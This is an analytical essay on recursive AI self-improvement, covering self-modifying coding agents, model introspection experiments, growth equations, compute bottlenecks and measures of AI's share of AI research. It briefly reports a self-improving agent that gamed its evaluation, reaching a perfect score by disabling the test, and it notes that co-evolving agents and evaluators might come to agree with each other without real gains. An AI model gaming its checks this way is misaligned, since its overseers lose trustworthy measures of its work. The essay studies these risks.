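A person discovered the problem by reading the changes. If the system had run unsupervised, it would have ranked this agent as its best. Moser and colleagues had shown mathematically that a series of updates can keep raising a test score while lowering the true score, and here a real system took such a step within two changes.

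### Testing for better designers

Good's argument depends on whether an agent can build better agents, which a programming score measures only indirectly. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 successor, an agent is scored by the combined results of all its descendants. In Chalmers's terms, its predecessor selects for G on the assumption that G′ will follow, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to estimate G′. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports 78.3 percent for a later successor on a set of the same size, but that system used a much newer model, so the higher score doesn't show that its search method is better.

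Programming is a convenient case because an agent that gets better at it is also likely to get better at editing its own code. Getting better at writing poetry might not help an agent in this way, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their paper on hyperagents. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements, and it can rewrite either. The researchers tried this on two tasks outside ordinary programming: predicting whether conferences had accepted certain papers, and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot.

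On the papers, accuracy rose from 0 to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for an agent that people had designed. The original agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of this gain means little. The robot result is more interesting. During training, the agents designed rewards only for walking forwards, but the final test asked them to get the robot's body as high as possible. The evolved agents nearly always produced rewards that made it jump, although standing tall would have been an easier answer.

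The researchers then tested directly whether the hyperagents had become better at making improvements. They froze the improvement procedure that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and gave it 50 attempts to produce an agent that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original procedure typically achieved no gain, while the evolved one achieved a substantial gain. The evolved procedures had added features such as a memory of past attempts and a record of which changes had worked. This is a small but real example of recursive improvement in the sense used here, but the models and tests stayed fixed, and the researchers say they have not shown improvement that speeds itself up.

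*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the tests change as well. Its evaluators evolve together with the agents they score, and the standard is fixed within each stage but can change between stages. This improved results on writing papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. Changing the tests could help when agents have outgrown an old one, but it also brings back the risk Zenil and colleagues described, that agents and evaluators may come to agree with each other without getting better at anything else.

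### What language models can detect in themselves

None of these systems looks inside its own neural network. Some evidence suggests that language models have a little access to their own internal states, but this access is unreliable.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by injecting concepts into models. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Lindsey found the pattern of activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, by comparing the model's activations on that concept with its activations on others. He then added the pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed one and named the concept, and if it reported the thought before its own writing could have revealed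 the concept.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and only when the pattern was added at the right layer and strength. The model didn't notice a pattern that was too weak, and its answers became confused if the pattern was too strong. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, so the successes were probably not lucky guesses. But a system that misses four out of five large changes to its own activations, even under the best conditions found, could hardly use this ability to redesign itself.

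Models can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. When Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one path through the network that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, it gave a common explanation that didn't match what had happened.

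There is better evidence for a more modest kind of self-knowledge. Felix Binder and colleagues reported in 2024 that a Llama model correctly predicted simple facts about its own answers, such as their second letter, 48.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model that had been trained on records of the Llama model's behaviour, was right only 31.8 percent of the time. This suggests that the Llama model had some information about itself that the records didn't contain. The advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks.

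No common training method relies on any of this. Gradient descent needs the slopes, which the training software calculates from outside. Self-play needs a winner, and the Darwin Gödel Machine needs a score. The closest exception is a method that rewards a model for being confident, which Xuandong Zhao and colleagues tested in 2025. Confidence is in a sense internal, but the training software calculates it from the probabilities the network assigns to its words, so the model never has to notice or report it.

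Better introspection might still help. A model that could accurately report why it had failed at a task could save its designers many experiments. It would be a source of good ideas, but someone would still need to test those ideas.

### Improving without a score

These experiments suggest that self-improvement depends more on the quality of the test than on self-knowledge. AlphaGo Zero improved enormously with a very good test and no self-knowledge. R-Zero also improved, but its answer key got worse each round, and an agent reached a perfect score by disabling the test. The comparison is rough because the systems also differed in tasks, models and computing budgets.

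*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Its system, ELITE, improves a coding agent without scoring it on programming tasks. In each generation, the agent reads its own source code, identifies seven weaknesses and writes a new version of itself to fix each one. The language model then compares the code of these versions and writes a single new agent that combines the changes that seem to work well together. Automatic checks confirm that the new agent runs and can use its tools, but don't measure how good it is.

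The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley systems. All three started from the same agent and used the same model. Darwin and Huxley used their scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, to guide their search. The table shows the percentage of tasks each final agent solved on those 60 tasks and on two other benchmarks that none of the systems had used.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
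|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

ELITE did almost as well as the others on the tasks they had practised on, and better on new ones. The Darwin and Huxley agents gained more than 26 points on the test they had practised on and almost nothing on others. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine paper, by contrast, an agent that evolved on SWE-bench also raised its Polyglot score from 14.2 to 28.9 percent. That agent started out much weaker, so its early improvements may have helped with almost any programming task. With a second language model, some of the Darwin and Huxley agents' gains carried over to the new benchmarks, but ELITE still did better on them.

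This partly supports the view that tests matter, because it shows that a narrow test can lead to narrow improvements. A version of ELITE that chose the highest-scoring of the seven agents reached 91.7 percent on the practice tasks, more than the full system, but did worse on the other two benchmarks. The automatic checks were also essential. Without them, the final agent solved 59.4 percent of the practice tasks and did much worse than the starting agent on the other two benchmarks.

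But ELITE does show that a system can make large gains by studying itself, without measuring the results. The agent reads its source code as any engineer could and learns nothing about the weights of its language model, so this is not introspection. The model can probably tell good code from bad because it learned from a lot of software that people had written and tested. If so, ELITE relies indirectly on those earlier tests, and its gains should run out once the model has applied what it already knows. The one run the researchers followed closely fits this. The first new agent that passed the checks raised the score from 60.0 to 81.7 percent, while the next four together added only 5 points, and the score fell twice during the run.

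Experiments could show that this explanation is wrong. If a system like ELITE kept improving for dozens of generations, on a kind of task that its model had not learned about in training and with no measure of success, then it would be doing more than using up old knowledge when it studied itself. Researchers could also keep the test the same and vary only what the system can learn about its own network. If accurate information about its activations led to much larger gains, or allowed gains to continue after they would otherwise have stopped, self-knowledge would matter more than the present evidence suggests. If a stalled system still failed to improve when given a much more reliable test, that would count against the importance of tests.

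## When improvements add up to an explosion

In the ELITE run described above, the later agents added far less than the first. A chain of successors can keep improving in this way and still gain little overall. Whether it leads to an explosion depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before, and on how long each generation takes.

### Gains that shrink

Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the first designer scores 100, its successors score 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9. The whole series multiplies the starting score by

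1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

No machine in it ever reaches 122, although every one of them builds a machine better than itself.

Intelligence can grow without limit even if each gain is smaller than the last. This would happen if the first gain were 10 percent and later gains were a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on. But intelligence would take more than 600 generations to double, and about 60 billion billion to reach the hundredfold increase in the earlier example. A proof that improvement has no limit is therefore little evidence that an explosion will happen.

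*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same problem with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number measures how strongly better AI feeds back into further research, relative to how fast research gets harder. In Chalmers's example, each gain produces another gain half its size, so the number would be about 0.5. Above 1, small improvements build on one another. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast while it stays below 1. For example, a company that buys twice as many chips every year may improve its models quickly even if those models contribute nothing to the research.

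### Shorter design cycles

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", the argument that Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose designers take two years to double the speed of computers. If the designers are themselves programs, they then run on the faster computers and do the next two years' work in one year. The cycles add up to

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Chalmers points out that the two explosions work well together. If each cycle also made the designers 10 percent more intelligent, the 49 generations in the earlier example and infinitely many more would fit into four years. He accepts that physics would stop this at some point.

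Manufacturing would stop it much sooner. The tenth cycle would last about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, which is too short to make a chip. If every generation also needed three months of work that faster thinking could not shorten, the 49 generations would take about 16 years. After the first few cycles, the pace would settle at one generation every three months.

This is why recent writers concentrate on software. Chan and colleagues note that developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while new hardware usually takes years to build. Training a leading model can still take three months or more. Developers can sometimes avoid this wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, but it is unclear how far that can go.

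### Three kinds of growth

Many of the mathematical models come down to one equation:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the level of intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, and c is a constant. The exponent k measures how strongly the current level of intelligence affects the rate of further progress. If k is 0, a system improves at the same rate however intelligent it is. If k is 1, a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. If k is 2, it improves four times as fast.

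The table starts each case at a level of 1, growing at 10 percent a year.

| k | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 4 | Years to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 20 | 180 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 46 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 9.9 |

If k is below 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. If k equals 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same. If k is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and at k = 2 the formula gives an infinite level after ten years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so k must eventually fall, but an explosion only requires k to stay above 1 for long enough.

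Because k depends on the scale chosen for intelligence, economists usually apply the equation to software efficiency, meaning how much a system can do with a fixed amount of compute.

### The returns parameter

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If researchers have put 1,000 years of work into a field and r is 2, another 1,000 years of work would double efficiency twice.

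Now suppose that AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed and nothing else limits progress. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling also requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. With twice as many researchers doing that work, the time it takes is multiplied by

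2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before, and therefore 0.71 times as long. When the first doubling takes 12 months, the total is

12 + 8.5 + 6 + 4.2 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 41 months

If r is 1, the extra work and the extra researchers cancel out, and efficiency doubles every 12 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, so successive doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months. These three cases correspond to k = 1.5, 1 and 0 in the growth equation, because k = 2 − 1/r.

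### What the data say about r

The best-known estimates, from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), cover computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial and reward. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of the three 90 percent intervals (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21) excludes values below 1.

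Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the average of these central estimates, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. In their model, r = λ/β, where λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research and β measures how quickly research gets harder. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, which is 76 percent as long when λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

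The value of λ looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so the result depends more on whether r is above 1 than on λ.

Two papers from Forethought, a research organisation, make a similar case. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated the process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, holding compute fixed. They used a middle value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their model also requires values for the initial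 speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software, and nobody has measured either. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the simulation paper worried that the formal presentation would make crude guesses look like evidence.

All these estimates have problems with their data. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Compute also grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements help much more when compute is plentiful. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Some of the progress attributed to research may therefore be progress that would have stopped if the supply of chips had. Chan and colleagues say this would make the estimates of r too high.

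Other problems could make the estimate too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better scaffolds. They also treat a more capable system as if it were just more researchers. But a thousand mediocre mathematicians may never find a proof that one outstanding mathematician would, so better systems could contribute more than these estimates suggest.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

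David Thorstad thinks that advocates of the singularity rely on implausible assumptions about growth. His first objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* is that good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and other economists. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

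These figures show that constant returns are a bad assumption, but they don't show that r is below 1. Chip density doubled about 20 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an r of about 5. For the whole American economy, the estimates of Bloom and his colleagues imply an r of about 0.3. Returns diminished in both cases, but only for chips would progress speed up if research effort grew in proportion to results. The comparison with AI is loose because Bloom's measure of effort was based on spending, which includes equipment as well as people. The figure for researchers alone would be lower.

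Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, gained a roughly constant number of rating points each time their computing power doubled. But this objection depends on how performance is measured. On the usual chess scale, every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The objection still counts against anyone who assumes that doubling the hardware doubles intelligence without saying how they would measure intelligence.

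He also objects that progress may be limited by whatever is hardest to improve. If people have to do a tenth of research work at their present speed, research could become at most ten times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit within the software. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI improves only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls.

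The remaining human work may keep shrinking, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better technology both produces more research from the same compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If tasks can't easily replace one another, the remaining human work soon limits what the first effect can achieve alone, but the second effect can remove that limit. This is a reason to treat capability separately from efficiency, since running a million copies of a system that can't choose promising experiments doesn't give it that ability.

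Thorstad next objects that energy, materials and the size of atoms limit improvement. Nobody disputes this, but a limit would prevent an explosion only if it were close to the human level, which Chalmers thinks is unlikely. Thorstad's examples from the chip industry don't show that the limit is that close, though they do suggest that approaching a limit becomes expensive.

Finally, Thorstad argues that such an ambitious claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have given little. One example is Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person. Another is Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance might be low because an AI system could quickly read huge amounts of existing text or move to computers that are already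 available. Each of these could produce a large jump, but only once. Thorstad was right that this is weak evidence for growth by several orders of magnitude. The estimates of r are better evidence because they could have come out clearly below 1, but their intervals are wide enough that his conclusion could still be right.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh had made some of the same points in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He warned, as McDermott had, that an AI system might improve itself forever and still level off. He also borrowed Vinge's example of a dog that thinks much faster. Such a dog would be no more likely to play chess. This is a good argument against inferring an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, but it is weaker when the fast thinker is already a capable researcher.

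Walsh adds that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He also thinks there is no reason why improvement should take off at human-level intelligence. Chalmers's version with a single capacity already allows for both points. But Walsh is right that reaching human level doesn't guarantee takeoff. In the equations above, the threshold depends on returns, so even a very intelligent machine's progress would slow down in a field with poor returns.

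### Yudkowsky's case from evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues for strong returns, mostly from the history of the human brain. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped favouring growth if the benefits had not outweighed this burden. Yudkowsky sees no sign that each further improvement took evolution vastly longer than the last, yet people can achieve enormously more than chimpanzees.

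Evolution also produced these results without getting better at design. An AI system that used each improvement to look for the next should do better.

The argument gives a reason to doubt that returns fall sharply just above the level of a chimpanzee, but it is hard to derive a value of r from it. Extra intelligence may have been useful because it helped people compete with one another, which is weak evidence of how much it helps with engineering. Much of the difference in achievement also comes from thousands of years of shared knowledge, as Chollet would say. Yudkowsky presented his paper partly as a call for someone to work out the returns more precisely.

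### Compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. If automated researchers produced a thousand times as many ideas but had the same number of chips, most of the ideas might have to wait to be tested. Whether this would prevent an explosion depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to compute and the company responds by using 2 percent more thinking per unit of compute, σ is 2. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Bakers and ovens, for example, are complements, because extra bakers are of little use without more ovens.

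The table shows research output as the amount of thinking rises and compute stays at 1. It uses a standard formula that weights the two inputs equally, so output also starts at 1.

| Amount of thinking | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

In the first case, output can never exceed 2, no matter how many researchers there are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which suspected that AI research might be like this because many other parts of the economy are. For instance, one well-known estimate of σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. With that value, unlimited thinking would raise output about fivefold.

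In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI research using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and they measured how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make thinking and compute good substitutes.

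They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the leading models that a company could run, because useful experiments may have to grow as those models do. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

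The second estimate is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, which is one of the two inputs whose effects they wanted to compare. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and training compute that year. The exact share matters only if it changed over time, and nobody knows whether it did.

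A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argued from history that σ can't be very low. Compute for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the number of researchers by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, most of the extra compute should have been wasted for lack of people to use it. The post's author replied that this mismatch disappears if you count only near-frontier experiments instead of total compute, because companies have enlarged their biggest training runs at least as fast as their total compute. He guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments had fallen slightly.

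So the disagreement comes down to how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. If they can test an idea at a thousandth of full size and trust the result, they can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. Whitfill and Wu show that this makes no difference to their conditions as long as the ratio of test size to full size stays fixed. But AI researchers who got steadily better at learning from small tests would in effect be able to run more experiments with the same compute. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient.

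That help has a limit, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for small and large runs by the same proportion. A company that uses the saved compute for a more ambitious model can run only as many large experiments as before. Buying more chips may not solve the problem quickly either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* warns that compute for experiments may become harder to obtain as building projects get larger and take longer.

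A company could settle much of this by randomly giving some teams more compute and others more researchers, and comparing their progress, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running the experiment with AI systems instead of human researchers, or just asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

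Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, combined the available figures in September 2026. They wanted to know whether AI has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model this happens when

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

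The return to research is estimated by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Both had roughly tripled each year, so the estimate used is 1. This return plays the same role as r.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Past models suggest that doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points, which gives 6.5 for the third term. They had almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they worked out how large it would have to be:

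1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make research about 15 percent more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

The actual effect seems to have been smaller than 15 percent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 percent a point, while 15 percent a point would have produced about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect a smaller effect on research as a whole than on people's own work, because research also needs compute.

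The comparison is useful, but it depends heavily on uncertain estimates of how fast software efficiency grows. Some estimates put that growth at ten times a year instead of three. If so, and if research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the rough estimate of 9 percent. The threshold would be about 42 percent at the lowest growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which is 1.5 times a year for small models.

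An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would have added 19 percent, which is more than enough. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has probably been rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely getting close to the threshold.

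However, AI may soon run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach. In one test, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept making progress for longer. The agents' results are weak evidence because they came from a single run, but they fit what happened to ELITE.

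The main calculation also leaves out revenue. Better models earn more money, which buys more chips, which train better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model, where it can produce an acceleration that software alone would not. They haven't yet estimated how strong the loop is, and they expect it to work more slowly than software improvement. They also consider a narrower outcome, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while other abilities, such as those that need scarce data, lag behind.

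METR tests what leading AI systems can do. In its *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the researchers, who both work there, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They ask AI companies to release more data. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public figures for the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems, which the calculation needs.

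## How much of AI research AI now does

Good assumed that designing machines is an intellectual activity like any other, so a machine could take it over. Nobody could test this in 1965. AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research and engineering is done by AI systems, and outside researchers have begun to check those figures.

"Automation" can mean different things in these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET on a 2025 workshop, uses the word for any use of AI that speeds up AI research. That would include both a tool that finishes a programmer's line of code and a machine that designed its successor alone. It therefore matters what people still did in each case and who judged the result.

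### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

Google DeepMind described an early case in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The AlphaEvolve coding agent evolves programs much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but it works on other software instead of its own. Two of Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version.

Google used AlphaEvolve, which depends on Gemini models, to improve the software that trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made that routine 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. It sped up another routine common in language models by up to 32.5 percent. It also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a forthcoming Google chip, and its rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity.

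This is an example of the feedback in Good's argument, but the effect is small. Judging by the figures, the matrix routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an instant version would have saved about 5 percent. It would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent to halve the training time. The change made Gemini cheaper to train but did not make it more intelligent. Google could, however, spend the savings on a better model.

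The mathematical results are more directly relevant to the step Good left out, because they include designs that people had not found. Since 1969, the best known method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers had needed 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. Google also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them and found a better one in a fifth.

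People supplied AlphaEvolve's problems and the means of scoring its answers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system for mathematics, found that a user has to describe the goal and usually provides a simple program to start from. The experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve therefore supports the claim that a machine can improve part of its successor once, when people have chosen the part and can measure the improvement.

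### Claude's share of the code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. People probably wrote less than the remaining fifth, because some of it came from other software and Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote.

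AI can write most of the code without doing most of the design. For decades, compilers have written nearly all the instructions that computers run, but people credit programmers with designing the programs.

Claude does more than a compiler, though, because it can work out how to solve a problem that a person has chosen. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the one responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says people would normally have needed two or three days.

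Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research the extra code represents. His simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that research depends equally on code and everything else:

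research output = √(code × everything else)

If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Assuming that code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes in the model barely changes the result.

The estimated gain changes more if Claude's code is longer than it needs to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI, although that figure was very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code has risen 4.4 times rather than eight, and a version of Kwa's model that accounts for some code being less important gives a gain of roughly two times. Researchers may also be writing programs they barely need because writing them has become easy. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked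 his mathematics but no other person did.

Even a researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done doesn't make the whole company 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall speed rises with the 0.55 power of the gain in labour:

2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.7

By the same formula, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of the whole.

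The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would more than double the overall pace. It was the median answer from 130 members of the company's research teams in March 2026, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In the METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed.

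### A speed test with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model the same research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the original code four times as fast.

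Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a real gain in training speed, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. For example, AlphaEvolve achieved a gain of 1 percent on Gemini's training software, which Google's engineers had already worked hard on.

The trend is more informative than the size of the gain, because every model did the same task. Each version of Claude helped its makers build later ones, and the later ones were much better at a task that AI researchers do. This is some of the best evidence for a chain in which each AI helps build a better one. But people also worked on every version, and the test can't separate Claude's contribution from theirs or from the effect of more compute.

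Anthropic has also tried a more open problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how well the weaker model did by itself and how well the stronger one did when trained on correct answers. The aim was to close as much of the gap between these two scores as possible using only the weaker model's supervision. If the scores had been 60 and 80, for example, a result of 70 would have closed half the gap.

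Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed the ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings with one another. However, people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The agents' method also didn't work as well on full-sized models, so its score was a poor guide to whether it would be useful.

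### Choosing the next step

Anthropic says that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. It tried to measure part of this ability using records of its researchers' work with Claude. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each one what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's suggestion was better.

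Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher could have done better, so an ordinary sensible suggestion had a good chance of winning. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent.

The improvement between models may be real, since the test used the same moments for each. But the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, which would require a random sample of decisions and a judge other than Claude.

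### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AI plays no part at level 0. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" and can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it is fully autonomous.

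Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. It had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, level 5 would require Claude to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

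"Leads" is a generous word for level 4, because a person still chooses the task and supervises the work. The growth is also hard to interpret, because if much of the work was just below level 4 in February, a small improvement in Claude could have moved a large share of it up to that level.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might give too much credit to work like its own. If it made the same mistake every month, the rise over time would be more reliable than the level in any one month.

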